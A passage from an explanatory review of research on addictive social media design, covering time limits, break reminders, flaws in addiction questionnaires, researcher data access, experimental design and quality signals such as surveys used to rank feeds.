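where a is the time spent on it and d is its addictiveness. With two platforms, the user adds up the benefits from both. The table shows the results for two amounts of available time, in arbitrary units.

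| Time the user has | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's benefit, one platform | User's benefit, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

When users have plenty of time, competition helps them. A single platform makes itself more addictive until joining is barely worthwhile. With two platforms, a user can drop the worse one and spend the time on the other, so both have to limit how addictive they are.

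When users have little time, competition harms them by making platforms more addictive. A single platform already gets all the time a user has, so it gains nothing by being addictive. Two platforms share that time, and each can take some from the other by becoming more addictive. Both could become less addictive without losing revenue, but neither wants to do so alone.

The same table shows that users would be better off in both markets if a law cut the available time from 1.00 to 0.69, although two platforms would still be somewhat addictive. Ichihashi and Kim find that when platforms compete, no limit on total time removes addictiveness completely, but a suitable limit on each app could. Voluntary limits don't work in the model because one person's limit wouldn't change what platforms do. Allcott's participants did choose limits, but they had self-control problems, which Ichihashi and Kim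 largely leave out.

Charging a flat fee for access is another possible remedy, because it removes the platform's reason to make its feed addictive. However, the fee can cost users more than they gain.

This theory has no data behind it, so it doesn't show which case describes real platforms. A lot depends on whether an addictive feature increases the total time people spend on apps or only moves time from one app to another. In the 2020 experiment with Meta, researchers moved some people to a chronological feed, and those people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so platforms take at least some time from each other.

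### Changing one feature

That experiment is also evidence on personalised ranking, although the chronological feed removed more than personalisation. The feed kept the endless scroll, and time on the apps fell by only about a fifth, so most use evidently did not depend on the ranking.

*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that changed the interface instead. Lee and colleagues disabled several attention-capturing features, including infinite scroll, and found 21% less distraction. Because they disabled the features together, the result can't show how much each contributed. Ruiz and colleagues kept the scroll but made people interact with each post before they could move on. Participants paid more attention to individual posts but found the repeated step frustrating. Neither experiment isolated the effect of autoplay or notifications.

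### Break reminders

TikTok and Instagram both have reminders to take a break. Meinhardt and colleagues compared a similar pop-up, which people could dismiss, with two gentler methods. One slowly covered the screen with dark spots, and the other made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. Both reached full strength after three and a half minutes. An Android app chose one of the three methods at random when someone had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without a pause.

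The researchers analysed a week of data from 104 people who had experienced all three interventions. Half of the pop-ups led people to stop scrolling within 7 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 seconds for the spots. Some of this difference is the time it takes to notice each intervention, since a pop-up is obvious immediately, whereas nine-tenths of the spots appeared in the last 30 seconds.

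The study had no group without an intervention, so it can't show how much scrolling any of these methods prevented. Some people would have stopped anyway. Participants also had a reason to stop quickly, because the researchers paid £0.50 for each completed questionnaire, and one appeared only when they stopped after an intervention. About 14% started another long scrolling session within five minutes of ending their last one. The study didn't record shorter sessions, so the true rate of return was probably higher.

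The comparison between types of user may be more reliable. People who scored low on a test of impulsivity gave all three methods similar ratings. Impulsive people rated the pop-up much higher than the other two methods, perhaps because they needed an unmistakable signal. But ratings of the pop-up fell quickly among people who kept scrolling after it appeared, while ratings of the spots stayed steadier.

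Tiredness may make reminders less useful just when people need them. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) describes an earlier week-long study of 72 people, who also saw a pop-up after 15 minutes. According to the paper's summary, sleepy participants were more willing to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it.

### Time limits that people can dismiss

TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors in March 2023, but it is only a prompt that users can easily bypass or switch off. ABC News reports that Kentucky's complaint cites TikTok's own test of the limit, in a passage the state had meant to redact. In that test, teenagers' average time on the app fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or about 1.4%.

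The complaint also alleges that TikTok judged the feature partly by whether press coverage improved public trust, and did not count a fall in teenagers' screen time as a measure of success. The company allegedly planned to reconsider the design if it reduced their time by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. TikTok spokesperson Alex Haurek replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. In the statement quoted by ABC News, he does not dispute the figure itself.

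In percentage terms, the limits in Phone Dashboard had an effect more than ten times as large as TikTok's. The two tests differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that stricter enforcement was the reason. Allcott's participants were adults who had chosen their own limits, with guidance, and many wanted to cut down, whereas TikTok gave teenagers a limit by default. Allcott and colleagues suspect that adolescents have less interest in such tools because they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

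Strict limits also have drawbacks. Meinhardt and colleagues cite studies in which people abandoned apps that locked them out, because they felt controlled. In one workplace study, software that blocked distractions helped people with low self-control focus, but stressed those with high self-control. A limit that nobody can override will sometimes block a use that the person would have approved of in advance.

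A short delay might avoid both problems. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen make people wait briefly before another app opens. If the temptation fades quickly, people deciding whether to scroll in a few minutes will choose more as they would have in advance, while those with a real reason to open the app can wait. To test this idea, Phone Dashboard let some people extend their limit as soon as they reached it, made others wait two, five or 20 minutes, and did not let the rest extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are comparing these groups in a separate study. On most phones, including those with Apple's Screen Time or Google's Digital Wellbeing, people can still override their limits immediately.

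## Why is addictive design so difficult to measure?

Experiments with time limits, payments and reminders mostly measure how many minutes people spend on their phones. A regulator who wants to restrict autoplay or endless scrolling needs to know whether the feature makes people use an app in ways they can't control, and whether this harms them. Researchers have no agreed method for finding this out. They disagree about what counts as addiction, and companies hold most of the records that could help settle the question.

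### Telling addiction from enthusiasm

Most studies of social media addiction rely on short questionnaires. The most popular, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has six questions, one for each feature that all addictions share according to a widely used model. People rate how often they experienced each feature over the past year, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often).

| Feature | What the question is about |
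|---|---|
| Salience | Thinking a lot about social media or planning to use it |
| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more |
| Mood modification | Using it to forget personal problems |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down and failing |
| Withdrawal | Becoming restless or troubled without it |
| Conflict | Using it so much that work or studies suffer |

Critics object that someone can think about a hobby constantly (salience) and want more of it (tolerance) without being ill. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, tested this objection on 2,761 pupils in Spain, whose average age was about 15. A model that treated salience and tolerance as one trait and the other four features as another fitted the pupils' answers better than a model with a single trait. Pupils who scored higher on the other four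 features were more depressed, anxious and lonely, while salience and tolerance went with better well-being. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want other researchers to stop counting salience and tolerance as symptoms. They also cite a satirical study that classified 69% of its participants as addicted to spending time with friends offline.

The result for salience and tolerance compares pupils with similar scores on the other four questions. It means that two people with the same total score can be in very different states. It doesn't mean that pupils who think about social media all day are happier than their classmates, because many of them will also have trouble cutting down.

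The number of "addicts" also depends on how researchers add up the answers. They can count a symptom as present at a score of 3 or higher, or only at 4 or higher, and can require more than half of the six symptoms or all of them. Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, applied all four combinations to the same answers. The share classified as addicted ranged from 1% to 15% among 573 British adults, and from 0% to 11% among 474 Americans. They prefer the loosest rule because it agreed best with groups they had identified statistically. But they had found those groups using the same six answers, so the agreement doesn't show that anyone in the high-risk group has a disorder.

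Asking people whether they are addicted gives a different figure from assessing their symptoms. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarizes a study by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. Of 380 American adults who used Instagram, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2%, or about eight people, had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think that most heavy use is habit and that news coverage encourages people to call it addiction. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". In an experiment with 824 other users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

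Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) found a much higher figure for TikTok in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, classifying 27% of 1,590 users as "highly likely addicted", and 39% of those aged 18 to 24. They used the loosest scoring rule and included 78 people who fell short of it but described themselves as addicted, a kind of belief that Anderson and Wood found unreliable. Without them, the figure would still be almost 23%. Age probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Anderson and Wood's participants were 44 on average. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, called their age the most important limitation of Anderson and Wood's study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025).

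Public warnings may affect the questionnaire scores too. *Beyond time spent online* (Lehenbauer-Baum, Klaps and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 291 people recruited on Instagram and Facebook. Those who said that warnings made them question their own habits had higher Bergen scores, even after the researchers adjusted for how much and why respondents used social media. Hours of use no longer predicted the score once the model included the other factors. This was a small pilot study, and the cause could run the other way, because people who are struggling have more reason to take warnings seriously.

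### What people remember and what companies record

Researchers often ask people how much they use an app, but the answers are a poor substitute for logged records. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* (Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, which means that one accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. In the paper's own study, 103 mostly young women said how often they had used TikTok in the past month and then shared their TikTok files. Among those who answered "sometimes", one had received 99 videos and another had received 19,526.

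Averages can be much more accurate than individual answers. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' estimates with tracking software on their phones. They reported an average of 1.44 hours of social media use, and the software recorded 1.64. But their addiction scores rose more than twice as steeply with reported use as with logged use (coefficients of 0.15 and 0.06, with margins of error that barely overlap). People who feel addicted may remember using their phones more, which would make a survey overstate the link between use and addiction.

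Researchers who want logs can ask users to request their own files and donate them. Yang and colleagues offered all 1,590 of their survey participants between $5 and $16 to do this, and got 107 usable files. TikTok's files go back only 180 days. They list when each video started but not how long the person watched, so the researchers had to estimate this from the time until the next video started. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), an audit of such files, found that Instagram also leaves out part of a user's history, and that Instagram and YouTube supplied inconsistent data when people repeated a request.

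Researchers can also try to get data through the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. They apply directly to the platform for public data. For other data, they must first convince a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers". According to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025), this vetted route opened in October 2025 and covers data on how platforms' recommendations and algorithms work. The DSA names behavioural addiction as one of the risks to consider, so studies of addictive design should be eligible.

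Hardly anyone has benefited so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May. In mid-September, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that regulators had not yet approved any, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. On the day the portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi requested TikTok data on paid political content, as they describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator turned them down in February on five of seven criteria. For example, they had not justified the data and time periods well enough, and had sent proof of their university posts in a language that the regulator does not work in. They accept much of the blame and now advise colleagues to prepare an application as they would a legal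 case, with their university's lawyers and security staff.

Even a successful application would leave large gaps. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, which makes it hard to follow people from TikTok to YouTube. They can request existing records, possibly including the results of a company's own tests, but they can't make a company run a new experiment. Regulators have stronger powers. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that the three companies failed to overturn demands by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for data that included how many users had seen harmful content. However, platform logs don't record whether users were glad to have spent an evening scrolling.

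### Valued use and compulsive use look alike

Time spent and retention rise both when people like a feed more and when they find it harder to stop, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's review of feed design, warns that features people dislike can raise engagement in the short run. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need some sign of whether people wanted to spend that time on the feed.

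| Possible measure | Why it might reveal compulsion | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regretted use | People who enjoyed an hour should regret it less than people who couldn't stop | Some may regret what they have heard they ought to regret |
| Night-time use | Logs record it, and it can cut into sleep | Some people work at night or simply like being up late |
| Failed attempts to stop | It comes closest to the idea of losing control | People who never try to stop can't fail |
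| Willingness to pay for limits | People in full control gain nothing from a limit | People who don't recognize a problem won't pay |

The files donated to Yang and colleagues give some idea of what logs can contribute. The users they classed as highly likely to be addicted watched TikTok for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for those least likely to be addicted. They did 56% of their watching between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with 49% for the least likely group, and returned every four to five hours on average, compared with about every nine.

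Their sessions, though, were hardly any longer. Both groups averaged between eight and nine minutes. A reminder that appears after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling would therefore not interrupt most of these visits. If the pattern holds more widely, whatever brings people back to the app may deserve as much attention as endless scrolling.

The differences were too small to identify individuals. Yang and colleagues trained software to pick out the 39 users classed as highly likely to be addicted, using viewing time, session patterns and similar data. It found 18 of them and wrongly flagged about nine of the other 68. A company has far more data and could probably do better. The questionnaire may also have caused some of the errors, since software can't reliably reproduce a classification that is itself unreliable.

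Failed attempts to stop look more promising as a measure than total use. "Relapse" is one of the four Bergen features that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues linked to distress, and a platform could look for it without asking anyone, by counting how often people override their own limits. Some of those overrides would be sensible, such as staying on to answer a friend. An advantage of measuring willingness to pay is that people must back their answers with money, as they did in Allcott and colleagues' self-control experiment. However, it measures demand for one particular tool, and someone caught in a collective trap might pay nothing for a personal limit but a lot for one that applied to all their friends.

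Combining these measures would help. Someone who watches until 2 a.m., says the next day that it was a waste of time, and has already tried to cut down is a much clearer case than someone who fits only one of those descriptions.

### Tests that end too soon

A launch test of one or two weeks can be misleading. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group. A team that looked only at the early result would have dropped a change that people came to like.

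The effects of changing a feed can also keep growing. When Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed on some users, their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, the drop averaged about a fifth over three months. Those volunteers were unusually heavy users, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a gradual decline if people use a feed partly out of habit.

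A short test can therefore be wrong in either direction. It may miss a habit that takes months to form, or count a burst of activity that later drives people away. The second error happened when Facebook withheld some of its quality filters from a group of users for two years. No simple correction fixes both errors. Three months is also not an established adjustment period, since the figure comes mainly from the YouTube case, and teenagers who have used an app for years may need longer.

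Long tests are rare because they are expensive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that one platform may run thousands of short tests a year, while most platforms never keep a holdout for longer than a quarter. Each holdout also ties up users who could have taken part in other tests, which is especially hard for small companies. Some companies look for short-term measures that predict long-term results. Pinterest, for example, asks users whether its suggestions inspire them.

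Teams also tend to launch whichever version did best, and the best of many results is partly luck. Even if twenty designs are equally good, one will come out ahead. The institute describes a simple remedy, which is to choose the winner using one part of the data and measure its effect using the rest.

### Friends, creators and rival apps

Tests on individuals can mislead about addictive features, as they can about politics, because they can miss changes in the use of other apps and in other people's behaviour. Suppose TikTok switches off autoplay for some of its users, who then spend 20 fewer minutes a day on TikTok but 15 more on YouTube. TikTok would record a 20-minute reduction, although the users' total screen time had fallen by only five minutes. Something similar happened in the 2020 election experiment.

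When one app switches off autoplay, some of the time people stop spending there may move to YouTube. If a law switched off autoplay on every app, less of that time might move, because YouTube would have lost autoplay too. A test on one app can therefore exaggerate the benefit of changing that app alone and understate the benefit of a rule for all of them.

Friends also make the effects of addictive design harder to measure. A teenager who stops getting notifications at night still has a reason to check the app if her classmates are chatting at midnight. If the whole class lost its night-time notifications, she would have less to miss. Creators respond too, perhaps less helpfully. If videos no longer started by themselves, creators would have to persuade people to tap on each one, and some would probably use more sensational titles. Even the platforms' longest comparisons with chronological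 feeds leave out these responses. Cunningham and colleagues note that these comparisons measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who make posts or on other users.

Giving everyone in a school the same version of an app would capture the effect on friends, but because pupils at one school resemble each other, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of pupils per school and r is the share of the variation between pupils that comes from differences between schools. With 100 pupils per school and r = 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so a trial that would have needed 1,000 unconnected teenagers would need almost 3,000, in 30 schools.

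### Harm that disappears in an average

Features also depend on each other. In an invented example, a company measures the average minutes people spend on its app each day.

| | With autoplay | Without autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scroll | 60 | 55 |
| "Next page" button | 52 | 40 |

Removing autoplay alone cuts use by five minutes a day and removing endless scroll alone cuts it by eight, but removing both cuts it by 20. The extra seven minutes can't be assigned to either feature. A company sued over autoplay could truthfully say that the feature accounted for only five minutes a day, and if it were later sued over endless scroll, it could say that feature accounted for only eight.

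Averages also hide differences between people. A 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. Staff from some platforms said they often see large differences between groups, while others said most ranking changes affect everyone about equally, so researchers have to check each case.

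Suppose a feature lowers the well-being of 3% of users by 0.5 standard deviations, which would be a serious effect, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect over all users is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 15.7/d² people in each of its two groups.

| Who takes part | Average effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
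|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.015 | 70,000 |
| Only the affected 3% | 0.5 | 63 |
| Users whom imperfect software flags as at risk | 0.049 | 6,500 |

A trial of 2,000 users split into two equal groups would have only about a 6% chance of detecting this harm, barely more than its chance of a false alarm if there were no harm. Facebook's much larger surveys might have missed it too. In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" changes and found no difference in well-being between users who had the changes and those held out from them for six months. Even with half of those people in each group, an effect would have needed to be at least about 0.018 standard deviations for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the feature that harmed 3% of users also made the other 97% happier by 0.02 standard deviations, the average effect would be slightly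 positive.

The last row of the table assumes software as accurate as Yang and colleagues'. Of every 1,000 users, it would flag 14 of the 30 who are affected and 126 of the 970 who are not. Nine in ten flagged users would be false alarms, and researchers would have to screen about 92,000 people to find enough affected users, a disappointing improvement on 140,000. Better ways of recognizing vulnerable users would help this research more than recruiting bigger samples.

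### What a convincing evaluation would look like

A platform could test three features in one experiment, for example autoplay, endless scroll and night-time notifications, by randomly switching each on or off independently. This makes eight combinations but doesn't require eight times as many people, because each feature's average effect comes from comparing one half of the sample with the other. Finding out whether two features reinforce each other is harder, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

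The groups should stay in place for at least six months, with results measured at two weeks, three months and six months to show whether effects grow or fade. Software on participants' phones should record their use of all apps, as it did in Allcott and colleagues' study, because a platform's own records don't show what people do after they leave it. In some schools or towns, everyone should get the same version.

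Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish which outcomes they will base their conclusion on and how large a change they would count as important. Time that users regret spending and use after midnight would be reasonable choices. They should also define the most vulnerable users in advance, perhaps as those who have tried to cut down and failed, and report results for them separately. If they chose the group afterwards, they could keep searching until they found one that happened to show harm, or no harm.

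Outside researchers can do only part of this work. They can pay people to install tracking software or a modified feed, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, 2026) describes how much engineering and coordination a large independent experiment takes, and how hard it is to construct good outcome measures. Only the company can change the app itself for a large random sample of users. The results would be more credible if independent researchers analysed the data and could publish whatever they found.

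### Acting before the evidence is complete

Some specialists think there is already enough reason for caution. Esther Rincón, a psychology researcher at San Pablo CEU University in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that clinicians are seeing very serious cases, including children who are failing at school or in conflict with their families. She considers endless scrolling potentially addictive, but does not want people to demonize social media. Another argument for acting early is that companies control the data and the experiments, and they have a reason not to look for proof if regulators won't act without it.

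Others think the evidence is too weak and that acting on it could do harm. Anderson and Wood want policymakers to use the word "addiction" more selectively, because their experiment suggests that telling people they are addicted makes them feel less able to change. Martín-María doubts that addiction treatments would help most heavy users, and suggests that these users turn off notifications or keep their phones out of sight. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues fear that the popular questionnaires classify healthy enthusiasm as an illness. Strict limits would also be a loss for the many people who use these apps without trouble.

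How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what the evidence will be used for. Switching off night-time notifications for children by default does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, and families can reverse it. People's willingness to restrict their own use is reason enough to try such measures, whether or not anyone has a disorder. The same evidence is far too weak to show that a quarter of TikTok's users are addicts, or that endless scrolling caused a particular teenager's depression.

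Cautious measures can also produce better evidence if companies introduce them at different times in different places. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and asks who will be able to check independently whether they work. If Meta introduced them a few months early in randomly chosen school districts, researchers could compare those districts with the rest. If every teenager gets them on the same day, researchers will have to compare use before and after, and try to separate the effect of the measures from the effects of school holidays, new apps and publicity about the settlement.

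## Which quality signals can a feed use, and what happened when platforms tried them?

Platforms record engagement automatically whenever someone scrolls. To rank by anything else, they need another source of judgements about each post, such as paid raters, the publisher's reputation, viewers' answers to survey questions, settings that users change or, increasingly, a language model following written instructions. Platforms usually add the resulting score to the value function with its own weight, but they can also use it to trigger a rule. For example, Instagram will not recommend certain sensationalist or misleading posts however much engagement they attract, according to *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) by Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies.

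### Paid raters and the software that copies them

Facebook built a clickbait filter in 2016 by having staff sort tens of thousands of headlines. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) defines a headline as clickbait if it leaves out information readers need to understand what the article is about, or if it exaggerates. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, because apples are bad only for people who eat too many every day. The filter looked for phrases that often appear in clickbait headlines.

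YouTube asks its raters harder questions, which it described in 2021: what expertise a topic needs, what reputation the speaker and channel have, whether the video delivers what it promises, and whether it is satire. Doctors help with medical videos. Software learns from these ratings and scores every other video. News videos with a high score for authority move up, and "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules, move down. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. YouTube presumably measured this large drop with its own classifier, so the figure would leave out any borderline videos the classifier missed.

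Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when bad posts are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are clickbait, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 45 clickbait posts and about 48 good ones. A platform that removed every flagged post would therefore remove more good posts than bad. Demotion is safer because a wrongly flagged post can still rank well if the ranking formula's other predictions for it are strong.

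Mistakes can also harm creators outside the feed. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's measure of "quality watch time" influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay as well as recommendations, even though people find it hard to decide which videos are "responsible".

### What the platforms' own tests found

Most of the public evidence on quality signals comes from a 2025 review by Cunningham and colleagues in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*. They combined published results with leaked documents and the recollections of platform staff, so outsiders can check some findings much better than others.

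| Test or measurement | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, above the holdout after three months | A YouTube executive, quoted in a business book |
| Facebook withholds quality terms from some users | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Leaked company document |
| The same Facebook users, later | Less active after two years | A journalist's book |
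| Twitter's chronological holdout | About 38% fewer posts seen a day | Published paper |
| Facebook's and Instagram's chronological feeds, 2020 | Time down about 20% and 10% over three months | Published paper |
| Facebook adds predicted "worth your time" answers when ranking political posts | 12% fewer views of misinformation in a 15-day test | Leaked company document |
| Predicted survey answers compared with real ones | Typical correlation of about 0.2 | One unnamed platform at the workshop |

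In tests at both YouTube and Facebook, low-quality posts raised activity at first and lowered it later. At Facebook, the terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. The drop may come late because people start opening the app less often only after misleading headlines have disappointed them several times.

The pattern is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The review gives no figure for the activity Facebook lost after two years. YouTube's 2021 account reports that demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and doesn't mention an early fall. That account comes from the same executive, Cristos Goodrow, so it isn't independent confirmation. Companies also have a reason to publicize cases where responsible behaviour was profitable.

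These tests suggest that companies lose little or nothing by demoting posts that disappoint the people who click on them. They provide little evidence about hate speech or partisan insults, which Cunningham thinks often keep people coming back.

### Judging the source

Raters can't keep up with every new post, so platforms also score the publisher. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook has used the range of people who trust a site, the traffic it gets from elsewhere on the web, and its position in the network of links between sites. A site that gets almost all its visitors from Facebook may just be good at exploiting the feed.

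Reputation can reveal problems that don't show in any single post. In 2019, a Facebook analyst found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already done well, so a rater looking at one of those posts might have found nothing wrong with it.

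Website scores now apply to very little of Facebook's feed. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* shows that only 1.3% of views in the American feed in early 2026 were of posts with a link to an outside source. For the rest, Facebook would have to rate the account that posted. New accounts have no record, and people can abandon an account with a bad one. Good reputations can also mislead. YouTube promotes official news channels and health authorities for some topics, and Arcamona and colleagues point out that it can end up promoting misinformation when a news channel spreads it.

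### Asking viewers about one post

Surveys let viewers judge quality themselves. YouTube asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It then trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings, holding back some survey answers to check the predictions.

The wording of survey questions matters a lot. Staff at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey therefore used mostly positive options, ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

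A correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers is weak, but it still makes a difference because a feed shows such a small share of the available posts. As in the earlier example of engagement and quality, picking the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would raise the average real answer by about half a standard deviation, even though many of the individual choices would be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers improves retention, although several platforms told them it did. Meta (2026) has since described a test on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. A random sample of viewers answered the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model then estimated how other viewers would answer, using the main system's engagement predictions and some other data. The software gave videos with a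 high estimate a modest boost and demoted those with a low one.

The model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rules of thumb it replaced. Meta's figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test data matched the viewer's interests. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules.

In a trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. A ranking that aims for better ratings would be expected to get them, so the rise in engagement is more informative. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure. The feed showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, which suggests that the survey added information that likes and watch time did not provide.

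Surveys measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a falsehood. YouTube gives the example of viewers who are very happy with videos claiming the Earth is flat. This is why it also uses raters for news and science.

### "Will you come back?"

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, asked people who had just seen a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Separate samples answered "Was this video worth your time?" (76,263 people) and the question about interests (58,872 people).

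The researchers then tested which answers helped predict whether someone would watch videos again the next day. Their basic model used the person's recent activity, information about the video and similar data.

| Information available to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "will you return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
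| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Five percentage points is a surprisingly large gain from one answer about one video. Part of it may reflect the person more than the video, since people attached to an app may answer "very likely" whatever they have just watched. But ranking depends on predicting which of two videos the *same* person would value more, and answers to a question could help with that even if they don't help predict who returns. That may be why Meta reports better retention from ranking by predicted interest, although answers about interest didn't improve the predictions in the table.

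For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate *p*, the probability that a viewer would answer "likely" or "very likely", leaving neutral answers out of the training data. The software then adjusted each video's score:

- if *p* was above 0.76, it added a fixed bonus, α
- if *p* was below 0.38, it subtracted β × (0.38 − *p*)
- otherwise it changed nothing

A video with *p* = 0.10 lost 0.28β, while one with *p* = 0.35 lost only 0.03β. The small penalty near the threshold was sensible because the researchers had set the threshold at a level where about 40% of the videos below it did not deserve demotion.

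The test ran for 14 days on a large video feed.

| Measure | Change (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |

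The paper reports these changes as percentage points in some places and percentages in others. For visits per user, only a percentage makes sense, and 0.030% is three extra visits for every 10,000. That increase is only just distinguishable from zero, and the paper lists only statistically significant results. The falls in complaints are much larger and more certain. The test is therefore better evidence that the new ranking removed videos people disliked than that it increased visits.

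People can also intend to return without being glad they came. Someone who expects to be scrolling again at midnight, but wishes they wouldn't be, should truthfully answer "very likely" when asked whether they will return. The "worth your time" question comes closer to measuring whether the visit was good, but it added nothing to the prediction of who would return. A company that ranks for retention would therefore choose the question about returning, though a user with a self-control problem might prefer "worth your time".

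For many people the choice may make little difference, since average answers to the two questions correlated at 0.63. A platform could also use both questions and hold back videos that bring people back but leave them feeling they wasted their time. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that users benefit in the longer run.

### News that people want and news that they click on

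Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight more posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but engaged with both about equally. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

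In interviews, 20 participants each chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. The sources at the top of these feeds were much more trustworthy than those at the top of a feed sorted by engagement. The participants' feeds leaned left and the engagement feed leaned right, but they mixed sources from the two sides to a similar degree. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, by contrast, ranking by stated preference removed posts from the other side. The results may differ because people choosing for someone else may pick what they think a person *ought* to see.

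The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers left out people who didn't have one. They excluded only four people for this reason, while 34 qualified, but the definition was easy to meet, since it only required people to engage with unreliable news and then give that kind of post no more than one coin. The interviews are more useful for showing what people would ask of a feed if they had an easy way to ask.

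### Buttons, defaults and written requests

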